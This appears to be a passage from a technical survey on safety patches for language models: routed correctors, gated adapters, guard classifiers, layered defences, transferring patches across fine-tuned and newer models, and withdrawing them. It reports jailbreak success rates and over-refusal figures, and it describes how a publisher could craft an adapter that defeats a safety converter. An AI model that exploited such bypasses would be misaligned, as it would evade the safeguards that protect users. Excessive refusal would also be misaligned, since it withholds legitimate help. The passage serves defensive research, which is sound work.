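The router sends each answer to the corrector for the highest-scoring harm. For example, an answer about a noisy neighbour might contain both an ethnic stereotype and advice to threaten him. If violence scores highest, the corrector may remove the threat and leave the stereotype. It may also remove both, because it was trained on answers that were safe overall, but the judges scored each rewritten answer on only one harm, so the scores don't show whether it does. Campbell and colleagues list the restriction to a single harm as a limitation and leave combinations of correctors to future work.

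An operator could run the router again on the rewritten answer and repeat until it finds nothing more to correct. Each extra check would take little compute, but each extra rewrite would delay the response by the time needed to generate another full answer. The second corrector might also restore something the first had removed, so the modules could still conflict through the text they pass along.

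### A gate that sets the strength of one adapter

*CLEAR* (2026) uses a single safety adapter and adjusts its strength to the estimated risk of each request. If h is the input to a layer, the output changes from Wh to

Wh + gΔWh

where ΔW is the adapter's update and g is a number between 0 and 1. To find g, the server runs the prompt through the model with the adapter off, and a small network, the gate, reads the activations at three middle and later layers. The server then processes the prompt again at strength g and keeps that value for the whole answer.

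The researchers trained the gate on about 260,000 labelled prompts from WildJailbreak, about half of them harmful. Besides the usual classification loss, each pair of a harmful and a harmless prompt in a batch adds a penalty of

max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless))

so the harmful prompt has to score higher by at least the margin m. The adapter learns only from safe answers to harmful prompts.

| Model and patch | Attack success, HarmBench | Wrong refusals, XSTest | GSM8K | MMLU |
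|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, adapter always on | 0% | 6.4% | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, gated adapter | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, adapter always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, gated adapter | 0% | 9.6% | 41.6 | 55.4 |

The gate avoided about four fifths of the loss in mathematics on Llama and about two fifths on Gemma. However, it doubled Gemma's wrong refusals, and Llama's MMLU score was slightly lower than with the adapter always on. The MMLU result suggests that the gate did not stay near zero on ordinary exam questions, because the score should barely have changed if it had.

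A gate may also be less necessary than these results suggest. Mou and colleagues trained a refusal adapter for Llama-3.1-8B that was always on, and it barely reduced the model's performance in mathematics. The training recipe may therefore cause much of the damage that the gate avoids here.

The gate separated harmful from harmless prompts better in larger models. It scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 78% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 96% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B. But the average scores for the two kinds of prompt differed by only 0.09 on the smaller model and 0.24 on the larger, so on the smaller model the adapter was almost equally strong for both. Attack success on that model still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%, and the adapter, rather than the gate, probably caused most of that drop.

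The gate can fail in both directions. Suppose the model refuses once an internal quantity exceeds 1, and the adapter adds 0.8 at full strength.

| Request | Quantity without the adapter | g | Quantity with the adapter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, gate correct | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.22 | Refuses |
| Harmful, gate too low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.74 | Complies |
| Harmless, gate correct | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 | Answers |
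| Harmless, gate too high | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.04 | Refuses |

A continuous gate softens some errors and makes others worse, compared with a switch that turns the adapter fully on above 0.5. If either request scored 0.6, the switch would make the model refuse. With the continuous gate, the model would still answer the harmless request (total 0.88), but it would also comply with the harmful one (total 0.98).

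The design could extend to two patches as Wh + g₁ΔW₁h + g₂ΔW₂h, so that they would interfere only on requests that opened both gates, but *CLEAR* does not test this. Its gate also reads only the prompt, so it cannot react when an answer becomes abusive partway through, as a toxicity patch often must.

### Correctors and classifiers outside the model

A corrector can also be a separate model, so it cannot interfere with any patch's activations. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained correctors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 pairs of original and improved answers. They trained each corrector first to copy answers unchanged, then to improve them. After a single training run, each corrector worked on answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights the researchers could not access.

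The 7-billion-parameter corrector made the answers of all 11 models less harmful on both sets of harmful questions. But it sometimes made good answers worse, and it lowered the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6% on HarmfulQA. *Stream Aligner* (2025) later applied the idea one sentence at a time. Its corrector copies or rewrites each sentence, and the main model continues from the result.

A separate corrector takes up additional memory. It also has to process the conversation from the beginning, because it cannot use the main model's stored keys and values. In the original design, it writes out every answer again, including the harmless ones.

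Guard classifiers use less compute because they block harmful answers instead of rewriting them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces one for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier reads the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

The system checks traffic in two stages to save compute. In an early version, a small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger classifier that used three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange it checks, then averaged over all traffic the small one uses 1/3 of a unit per exchange and the larger one 1/10, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. The final version therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted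 sum of activations that the main model has already computed. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier.

This system uses about one fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that reads every exchange, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and none found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

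Cunningham and colleagues could set their first stage to flag far more exchanges than the system would block, because a flag only requests a second check. Campbell and colleagues' router has no second check. A vendor could add one by setting the router to flag doubtful answers too and letting a stronger classifier decide which of them need correcting.

### Layers around a whole application

An application can also combine filters, usage limits and access controls around the model. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) measured which threats each layer stopped by running the same automated attacks on four small test servers. The first had no defences, the second had a filter for known jailbreak phrases, and the third had usage limits, including a cap of five requests per second. The fourth had the filter and the limits, plus a login for tools and removal of confidential data.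 The table counts the weaknesses the attacks exposed.

| Threat | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised use of tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The usage limits cannot detect jailbreaks or leaks. They stopped these attacks because the prompts arrived in quick bursts and the server rejected every request above its limit. When Maiorano sent 60 attack prompts more slowly, the usage limits blocked none of them. An operator who raised the limit for a heavy user could therefore expose 24 weaknesses unrelated to resource use. The phrase filter also blocked only 20% of a larger set of jailbreak prompts and 5% of their paraphrases. The servers were simple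 stand-ins for real applications, so the counts illustrate how one layer can hide gaps in another, but not how often this happens.

Layers can also break each other's code. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences for an agent that keeps memories of past conversations. The code wrapped the defences around the memory store, one inside another. One defence, which filters memories as the agent retrieves them, was written to work on the store itself but was given another defence instead. It crashed on every question until Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. If the filter had silently passed every memory instead of crashing, the fault would have been harder to notice and the results could have looked valid.

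After the fix, the four defences together increased the number of tokens processed by 4.5%, and Bhowmik found no loss of accuracy in conversations without attacks. But the filter withheld at least one memory when answering 14.9% of questions, and only two of 50 sampled removals were justified, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

### Errors, delay and the cost of another module

| Design | If it misses harm | After a false alarm | Added delay | Adding a module |
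|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches always on | No classification to miss | Does not apply | Depends on the patches | Test with the existing patches |
| Router and correctors | The harmful answer goes out | A corrector rewrites a harmless answer | A short check, plus a second answer if flagged | Train a corrector and retrain the router |
| Gated adapter | The adapter stays weak | The model may refuse | A second pass over the prompt | Train an adapter and a gate; untested |
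| Separate corrector | It copies the harmful answer | It may worsen a good answer | A second model writes every answer | Retrain the corrector or add another |
| Two-stage guard | The harmful answer goes out | An extra check, then perhaps a refusal | Very little for most requests | Retrain both stages on the new risk |

Routing saves the most work in testing. The plan for ten always-on correctors needs 57 runs, 45 of them for pairs. If only one corrector can run at a time, the vendor can skip the pairs and test the base model, each corrector alone and the complete system, which takes 12 runs. But retraining the router for an eleventh corrector may change how it classifies the first ten harms, so the vendor has to retest the complete system on all ten.

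The drawback of routing is that every corrector depends on the router. If the router flags a share r of harmful answers and the correctors repair a share c of those, a share 1 − rc stays harmful. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.95, 14.5% of harmful answers stay harmful, and even perfect correctors would leave 10%. When the router classifies a harmful answer as harmless, none of the six correctors runs. Sending the answer to the wrong corrector is less serious, since that corrector may still remove the harm. With patches that are always on, the others keep running when one fails. A vendor might therefore keep its patch for the most serious risk always on and route only the rest.

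A router that crashes or times out can have the same effect as one that misses the harm. An earlier version of Bhowmik's code treated a safety check that still failed after several attempts as a verdict of "benign", so the defence could stop working without anyone noticing. The current version stops the run instead. A vendor should decide in advance whether the software withholds an answer when the router returns no verdict.

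## Carrying a safety patch to fine-tuned and newer models

All of these designs assume that the base model has not changed since the vendor trained its modules. But the recruitment firm may fine-tune the model on its own job adverts, and five months later the vendor releases the next version. After either change, the vendor needs to know whether an old patch still loads and whether it still protects people.

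Whether a patch loads onto another model depends only on sizes. A soft prefix loads onto any model of the same width. A steering vector also requires the model to have the layer it was made for, and a LoRA adapter requires every matrix it changes to have the same shape as before. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both have a width of 4,096, so a prefix trained for one would load onto the other without an error, even though its vectors were fitted to different embeddings.

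| Change to the model | What loads | Evidence that an old patch still protects |
|---|---|---|
| A customer fine-tunes the same base | Prefixes, adapters and vectors | Good for refusal adapters designed for this |
| The vendor changes the weights but not the shapes | Prefixes, adapters and vectors | One safety study, with large side effects |
| The vendor changes the architecture | Rarely an adapter; a prefix or vector if the sizes match | None; researchers usually train a new patch |

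A patch that loads on a fine-tuned model can still fail in two ways. Suppose again that a model refuses once an internal quantity passes 1, that a harmful request brings this quantity to 0.5, and that a rank-one adapter adds 0.6 times the match a·x. With a = (1, 0) and x = (1, 0), the total is 1.1 and the model refuses. Fine-tuning might lower the model's own contribution to 0.3, which makes the total 0.9. It might instead change the activations for the same request to x = (0.6, 0.8), so that the adapter adds only 0.36 and the total is 0.86. The model complies in both cases, although the adapter has not changed.

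### One adapter for many fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer's data is harmless. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, build one safety adapter per model and reuse it on versions fine-tuned for different tasks:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on 320 harmful examples, which damages its safety training.
2. They attach a LoRA adapter to every layer of the damaged copy. The adapter learns to give safe answers to harmful requests and to match the aligned model's token probabilities, while harmless examples protect general ability.
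3. They measure the average size of each layer's activations on harmful data, μ_h, and on harmless data, μ_b. Each layer gets the score max(0, μ_h − γμ_b), where γ is a constant, and they keep the adapter only in the top 70% of layers.
4. For each fine-tuned model, they multiply each remaining layer's update by a number α and adjust only these numbers. This takes 64 harmful requests and 64 examples from the customer's task. Every α starts at 1, and a penalty keeps it from moving far.

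The researchers tested five models, each fine-tuned separately on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning raised average attack success from 32.21% to 39.91%, and the adapter lowered it to 28.44%. The paper's headline figures of 7.70% and 11.48% are these differences in percentage points. The relative changes are a 24% increase and a 29% decrease. Accuracy on the four tasks stayed at about 90%.

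The averages hide large differences between models. These figures average the paper's results over the four tasks and three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Original attack success | Fine-tuned | With the adapter | Effect of the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% | −21.5 points |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% | −11.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | −10.4 points |
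| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | −9.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | −4.4 points |

The adapter's effects on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B differ partly because fine-tuning had damaged their safety by different amounts. Fine-tuning had raised Llama's attack success rate by only 3.5 points, and the adapter brought it back to just below its original level. But fine-tuning had barely reduced GLM-4-9B's safety, and the adapter still halved its attack success rate. The adapter therefore makes some models safer than they were before fine-tuning, perhaps because it was trained on safe answers as well as the aligned model's probabilities. It is unclear why it added so little to Llama's safety.

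Refitting α adds little to the protection gained from adding the adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 49.6% on one set of requests. Adding the adapter with every α fixed at 1 lowered the rate to 36.0%, and refitting α lowered it to 34.6%. Adding the adapter without refitting achieved about nine tenths of the total reduction, so a vendor could skip the refit for customers who will not share examples.

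The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, a moderation model called Beaver-dam-7B, rated 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers harmful. A second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, flagged 80 of 2,400 sampled answers, or about 3%, compared with 56 before fine-tuning and 11 with the adapter. Both judges' results show that the adapter helped, but they differ widely on how unsafe the model was. The main tests also do not measure over-refusal. The customers' tasks all have a fixed set of short answers, so their accuracy scores would not show whether a model had become too cautious in ordinary conversation.

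### Training against a series of damaged models

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload and then serves the resulting models. Some customers upload harmful data, by accident or on purpose. The company trains one safety patch per base model and adds it to every customer's version without adjusting it.

To prepare the patch for models it has never seen, the trainer alternates between two steps:

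1. With the patch switched off, update all the base model's weights on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary ones. This imitates a customer's fine-tuning.
2. Freeze the damaged model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch on refusals and ordinary answers.

The damage accumulates, so the patch has to work on a long series of models, from nearly intact to badly corrupted. The patch is a rank-64 adapter, but it can repair models in which every weight has changed.

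The researchers tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B after training each model for five passes over a customer's data. The table shows attack success rates, converted from their safety rates. The mixed sets combine a harmless task with 500 harmful examples.

| Customer's data | Llama, no patch | Llama, patched | Qwen, no patch | Qwen, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 82% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
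| 500 harmful examples | 90% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 89% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Dialogue summaries, mixed | 89% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Database queries, mixed | 80% | 2% | 96% | 6% |
| Mathematics, mixed | 88% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

TRACE's patch changed scores on the customers' own tasks by at most 1.7 points. SafeDelta, a rival method that removes suspect parts of the customer's update, was about as safe on the mixed sets but cut Llama's mathematics score from 40% to 2%. TRACE's patch also remained effective when customers trained for longer, with a worst attack success rate of 1.3% after 30 passes.

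The patch needed to be trained on the whole series of damaged models. In a test where 9.6% of answers were safe without a patch, the full method raised that share to 100%. A patch trained only on the intact base model raised it to 16.0%, perhaps because an intact model already refuses most harmful requests and leaves little for the patch to learn. A patch trained only on the most damaged model did not help, with 9.0% of answers safe. Li and colleagues suspect that each of these restricted patches fitted only one state of the model.

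This raises a concern about SafeGene, whose adapter also comes from a single damaged copy. That adapter transferred, but only to models that customers had fine-tuned on harmless tasks using small adapters of their own. It may not work after a model has been fully retrained on harmful answers.

TRACE's patch also improved some other methods of merging a patch with a customer's model. RESTA, for example, normally adds the difference between an aligned model and a deliberately unsafe one, at an adjustable strength. With the same strength for all customers, RESTA could make 74.4% of a malicious customer's answers safe only by cutting a benign customer's task score from about 50% to 6.3%. With TRACE's patch in place of that difference, RESTA reached 97.8% safe answers and a task score of 46.3%. Adding TRACE's patch directly gave better results on both measures, at 99.7% and 50.4%. The patch did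 not improve SafeLoRA, probably because SafeLoRA uses a patch only as a guide to which parts of the customer's update to remove.

These are the strongest results for reusing a patch on fine-tuned models, but they don't cover over-refusal. The training pairs every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, and the researchers did not test the finished patch on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The MMLU score fell only from 68.3 to 68.0, so the patched model does not refuse everything, but it could still refuse a teacher's question about hate speech. The researchers leave for future work both these borderline requests and customers who adapt to the patch.

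The unpatched models may also have been less dangerous than the table suggests. GPT-5.6-Luna classified 58% of the answers to harmful requests as refusals when it judged a model trained on the 500 harmful examples, whereas the main judges rated at most 10% of such models' answers safe. The judges nearly agreed when the patch was applied.

Other patches change the model that a safety patch is attached to, just as a customer's fine-tuning does. A vendor could therefore try the same approach with them, attaching different ones at random while it trains a new patch, much as MOSAIC varied the active categories during training. TRACE does not test this, and the only damage it simulates is the loss of refusals, so its patch may offer no protection against, say, a bias patch that changes the model's style.

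### Rewriting the customer's own adapter

A customer who downloads a medical or legal adapter usually has neither its training data nor a safety dataset. Arazzi and colleagues designed their converter to fix unsafe adapters in this situation. It takes the adapter's matrices as input and returns corrected ones, rather than adding a second module.

The researchers train the converter on their own pairs of adapters, one trained with safety data and one without. The converter contains two networks, one making small corrections that preserve the adapter's expertise and the other making large corrections that often erase it. A router blends the two using simple statistics of each matrix, such as its average and size. The customer needs no data and runs the conversion once.

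Across seven base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, conversion cut average attack success from about 70% to 13%. Adapters trained with safety data from the start had a much lower rate, 1.4%. Accuracy on expert questions fell by 3.7 points on average. The converter also worked on fields it wasn't trained on, where attack success was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher according to one judge.

Results were weaker on 14 adapters published by other people. The share of coherent, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, including one that gave risky financial advice, whose harmful answers fell from 63% to 16%. The other two became slightly worse. Of 1,000 answers to harmful prompts, 207 changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful, so conversion can make a customer's model answer a harmful prompt it previously refused.

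A publisher who has the converter can also defeat it. The researchers optimised an adapter so that conversion would turn it back into the unsafe version, and the converted model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% with an ordinary converted adapter. The vendor also needs a new converter, and new pairs to train it, for every base model.

### New weights in the same shape

When a vendor retrains a model without changing its architecture, old adapters still load but can lose accuracy. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with adapters that had learned how individual users tag films. Each adapter was copied from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a retrained version with the same layers and vocabulary. Accuracy fell for 18 of 19 users, and the average drop was 7.2 points.

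The copied adapters also got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The average doesn't reflect all of these errors because the new model corrected other mistakes. A vendor moving a safety patch should therefore compare the two models' answers one by one and look for harmful requests that the old model refused but the new one answers.

How well a safety patch carries over to a newer model depends on what the vendor changed. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that an old adapter's usefulness varied with the kind of further training Llama-3.1-8B had received. Aharon and colleagues merged an adapter made for Llama 3 into Llama 3.1, and the transfer went badly.

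The best safety evidence concerns a move from a pretrained model to its finished chat version. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small adapters on about 18,000 synthetic documents based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The documents showed an AI giving ethical advice under pressure and contained no jailbreaks. A second adapter learned from similar documents without the ethical content, and the researchers subtracted it to remove the effects of style:

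ΔW = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

Both adapters were fitted to the pretrained model, and the difference between them was then applied unchanged to the chat model. The results below are averages over three training runs.

| Qwen3.5-4B, chat version | Without the adapter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, four single-message jailbreaks | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| Attack success, two multi-turn attacks | 97.1% | 67.0% |
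| Over-refusal on XSTest | 5.0% | 24.3% |
| MMLU | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 45.8 | 25.0 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 78.3 | 64.0 |

The protection clearly carried over, even though extensive further training separates the two versions. Heavy side effects carried over too, with the programming score falling by almost half and needless refusals rising nearly fivefold. The transfer itself may not have caused them, because training on the chat model directly was not consistently better. An operator can reduce the adapter's strength to get fewer refusals, but this also reduces protection.

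Adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B also transferred, with somewhat smaller and less regular effects. In all three cases, the adapter was moved from a pretrained model to a chat model built from it. A company's next annual release may start from a new pretraining run, in which case its activations may have little in common with the old model's, even if every matrix has the same shape.

### A different architecture

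Some upgrades remove the layers or matrices that an adapter modifies. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 attention layers. Its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, and 18 of them use a different mechanism that lacks the same matrices. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

A few methods try to convert an adapter's weights for use on a different model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) uses singular value decomposition to align the main directions of the two models' weight matrices, then projects the adapter from one to the other without data or training. It reports strong transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *LoRA-X* (2025) moves adapters between image generators, but only if training kept the adapter within the main directions of the base model's weights.

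Refusal adapters may be a poor fit for conversion methods that keep only the base model's strongest directions. Mou and colleagues found that their refusal adapters had little overlap with those directions, so such a projection could discard much of the patch. A vendor would need to measure attack success after the conversion, because tests on ordinary tasks would not detect the loss.

The alternative is to train a new patch to copy the old one's behaviour. Trans-LoRA, as *GRAFT* (2026) describes it, trains a new adapter on synthetic examples with the old one as a teacher. Chen and colleagues do something similar on a phone. The phone first runs the old model and its adapter on stored prompts and records the answers. It then unloads that model and trains an adapter for the new one to reproduce those answers. When the task is tagging films, the new adapter is trained to match the old model's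 probability for each tag, because the two models' tokens differ too much to compare. When the task is writing headlines, it is trained to imitate the old model's text.

On film tagging, this preserved the old accuracy across three changes of model generation and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the users' own labels. Prompts generated by the new model worked less well than stored ones. A vendor of safety patches should therefore keep its harmful prompts, especially since a new model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse to write them.

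A new patch trained to copy an old patched model also learns that model's failures, a drawback that matters more for safety than for film tags. If the new release is already safer than the old model with its patch, copying could make the new release less safe.

A safer teacher avoids this problem. The toxicity prefixes for Llama-2-7B worked best with teachers from other model families. Arif and colleagues also tried the same three teachers on two more models. The table shows the share of test prompts that still led to toxic text.

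| Patched model | Aya-23 teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-3 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 1.7% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.3% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 23.3% |

For Llama-3, the teachers differ by only about six of 120 prompts, and the model receiving the patch seems to matter more than the teacher. So a vendor cannot assume that the data behind a good patch for one model will produce an equally good patch for the next.

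In what the paper calls cross-model transfer, the researchers trained a new prefix for every pairing and reused only the teacher's answers. Retraining a short prefix takes little compute. Vendors may do better to preserve the prompts, answers and tests behind a patch than its weights.

Testing is likely to take more work than training. None of these studies moved two safety patches to a new model together, and a pair that worked on the old model may conflict on the new one. A vendor with ten patches whose order does not matter would have to repeat all 57 runs of the earlier test plan. The vendor should first test the unpatched release and each patch alone, because the new model may no longer need some of the patches. Each patch dropped removes up to ten runs from the plan.

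## Versioning patches and withdrawing them

A vendor that withdraws a patch or repeats an old test has to know exactly which files were running together. Suppose the recruitment firm reports that its model has started writing about nurses as women again. The vendor can investigate only if it can rebuild the firm's installation, and the description "Llama-2-7B with the bias patch" omits most of the details needed to do that.

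### What a release record must contain

| Item | Example for the bias patch | Possible failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Llama-2-7B, with a hash of every weight file | The patch loads on a similar model and damages it |
| Tokenizer and chat format | A hash of each file | The same request turns into different tokens |
| Number format | 16-bit, or 4-bit AWQ | Compression weakens the patch and nobody notices |
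| Patch file | Version 1.2, with hash, rank and scaling rule | The patch runs at the wrong strength |
| Combination | Toxicity patch first, then bias patch, both unmerged | A different order gives different behaviour |
| Patches active in training | Toxicity patch 1.0 | Nobody knows that one patch depends on the other |
| Router or gate | None | The router selects a module that is no longer there |
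| Test results | Scores for every combination on offer | The vendor has no known safe state to return to |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if anything in the file changes. This makes it more reliable than a name. Aharon and colleagues checked an adapter's base model by comparing names, but their own copy of Llama 3.1 came from the group NousResearch. Taken literally, their check would reject a sound adapter whose file lists Meta's own upload as its base model. A publisher can also change the files behind a name. The researchers therefore listed part of the SHA-256 hash of each Llama adapter they considered, so others can confirm they have the same file. A hash does not show who made a file, so the vendor should also sign the record digitally.

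An adapter's strength depends on a setting outside its two matrices. Hugging Face's LoRA guide to PEFT, its library for training adapters, gives two rules for scaling the update BA. The original rule multiplies it by α/r and a later one by α/√r, where r is the rank and α is a constant that the trainer chooses. With α = r = 16, the factors are 1 and 4, so an operator who applied the wrong rule would run the patch at four times or a quarter of its intended strength.

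### What existing tools record

Current software keeps only part of this record. vLLM, a program for serving language models, gives each adapter a name, an ID and a file path, according to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*. The operator can also enter the base model, which appears as the adapter's "parent" in the server's list of models. The older way of loading adapters leaves this entry blank. The list has no field for test results or for another patch that was active during training.

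The example path in vLLM's guide includes a commit ID, which identifies one saved state of the adapter's repository. The guide tells readers to check for the latest ID. A vendor that wants to reproduce a deployment should keep the ID of the version it tested, even after a newer one appears.

Apple ties its adapters to the base model much more tightly. Developers could train adapters for the language model built into Apple's devices, but each version of the training toolkit matched particular versions of the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to train a separate adapter for each toolkit version and to host the files on a server, so that each device downloads only the compatible one. This protects users from silent mismatches like the Llama 3 adapter that loaded on Llama 3.1, but it also makes every adapter depend on Apple's plans. Toolkit version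 26.0.0 is the last and doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. In the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked for an update and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27.

These adapters were mainly for teaching the model new skills. If a developer had used one as a safety patch, the operating system upgrade would have withdrawn it, whether or not the patch was still necessary with the new base model.

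### Leaving out a prefix or unmerged adapter

To withdraw a prefix, an operator stops placing it before requests. An unmerged adapter is also easy to withdraw. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, an operator can disable the adapter, which keeps it in memory, or delete it. Disabling is convenient for a test, but a later command can switch the adapter back on.

Serving software can also reload a withdrawn patch. When a request names an adapter that vLLM has not loaded, vLLM can search a directory for it. If an operator unloads a patch but leaves its file in that directory, the next request for the patch will probably load it again. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the company's serving system, Dynamo, loads and unloads adapters without restarting its workers and caches downloaded copies. To withdraw a patch, the operator therefore has to remove it from the server's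 memory, search directories and caches.

An operator who withdraws an ordinary adapter or prefix during a conversation also has to discard the keys and values stored while it was active and process the text again. Otherwise, the withdrawn patch will continue to influence new answers. Even after reprocessing, the conversation still contains the answers that the patched model wrote earlier.

Removing an adapter may not restore the original model, because some training methods change the base weights. According to Hugging Face's guide, OLoRA and LoRA-GA do this before training begins. Suppose a weight is 5, and the method moves 2 of it into the adapter, leaving 3 in the base model. Training then raises the adapter's share to 2.5, so the patched weight is 5.5. Removing the adapter gives 3, not 5, and loading the adapter on a clean copy of the model gives 7.5 instead of 5.5. The vendor can avoid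 both errors by saving only the change from the original weight, 0.5, as an ordinary adapter.

### Subtracting a merged adapter

Subtracting a merged adapter leaves a rounding error. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. A weight of 9.98 plus an update of 0.05 is 10.03, which the computer stores as 10.0. Subtracting 0.05 then gives 9.95 instead of the original 9.98. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps between two and three significant digits, so such errors are normal. They are usually small but can accumulate if an operator merges and removes patches repeatedly.

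The operator also needs the adapter. PEFT has one merging command that discards the adapter and another that keeps it for later removal. A vendor that uses the first command needs a separate copy of the adapter file. With either command, reloading a clean copy of the base model is safer.

Subtraction fails if the vendor combined patches by a rule other than addition. In the earlier example of TIES-Merging, three updates of +0.9, −0.3 and +0.05 changed a weight by +0.9. Subtracting the first update would return the weight to its base value. Merging only the other two would change the weight by −0.3, because TIES would drop the smallest update and no longer discard the negative one. To withdraw a patch from such a merge, the vendor has to merge the remaining patches into the base model again.

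If a customer later fine-tunes the merged model, its weights become W₀ + BA + D, where D is the change from the customer's training. Subtracting BA leaves W₀ + D, but D came from training a model that contained the patch, and nobody has tested it without the patch.

### Undoing sequential training

Sequential training overwrites one patch with the next. When Arif and colleagues trained their toxicity prefix further for gender bias, they changed the same 50 vectors. No part of the resulting prefix addresses only one of the two risks, so the vendor can undo the gender-bias training only by loading a copy saved before it began.

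Even that copy would not help the company with the hate-speech complaint. The company wants to withdraw the toxicity patch and keep the bias patch, but the saved copy is the toxicity patch, so it would have to train a new bias patch from the beginning. Restoring a saved copy can undo the most recent stage of training, but it cannot remove an earlier stage and keep the later ones.

Researchers have looked for ways to reverse changes without a copy of the original model, mainly for edits to facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) covers the case where only the edited model remains and the user wants to reverse some edits but keep the others. It assumes that another method has already identified the edits. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) trains a prefix that makes an edited model give its original answers, but the training uses the original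 model as a teacher, and a vendor that still has that model could load it instead. Both methods aim to recover particular facts approximately, a much narrower task than undoing a safety patch that changes answers to many kinds of request.

### Removing a routed module

In Campbell and colleagues' routed system, the router can still select a deleted corrector. The researchers expect adding or removing a corrector to require only minor retraining of the router, but they did not test removal.

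If an operator withdraws a corrector and blocks its category in the router, harmful answers could reach users uncorrected. Suppose the router scores an answer 0.60 for violence, 0.25 for no harm and 0.15 for general harm. With the violence category blocked, "no harm" has the highest remaining score, and the violent answer goes to the user unchanged. Until the router has been retrained, the vendor should keep the category and either send those answers to the general corrector or withhold them.

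### A patch that depends on another patch

The least visible problem arises when a vendor trains one patch with another attached. Suppose the company trains its bias patch, P₂, on the base model M with its toxicity patch, P₁, attached. It tests the two patches together and releases them, then withdraws P₁ because of the hate-speech complaints. M is intact, but P₂ now runs on M alone, and nobody trained or tested it that way.

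P₂ may have learned to counteract P₁. Suppose P₂'s training data includes ordinary questions about prejudice, which P₁ makes the model refuse. P₂ then learns to reduce refusals so that the model answers these questions. In this simplified example, the model refuses when an internal quantity exceeds 1. P₁ adds 0.7 to that quantity and P₂ subtracts 0.3.

| Request | M | M + P₁ | M + P₁ + P₂ | M + P₂ |
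|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about prejudice | 0.4, answers | 1.1, refuses | 0.8, answers | 0.1, answers |
| Request for abusive text | 1.2, refuses | 1.9, refuses | 1.6, refuses | 0.9, complies |

After the company withdraws P₁, the model writes abusive text that the unpatched model would have refused to write. The company expected only to lose the benefit of P₁.

P₂ may instead have come to rely on P₁. If P₁ already reduced some biased answers, P₂ would have had less to learn and might be too weak alone. A stacked prefix also depends more directly on the one before it. In the stacked version of Arif and colleagues' experiment, the second prefix was trained in positions 51 to 100, where its vectors could attend to the first. When the first is removed, the second moves to positions 1 to 50 and has no earlier prefix to attend to.

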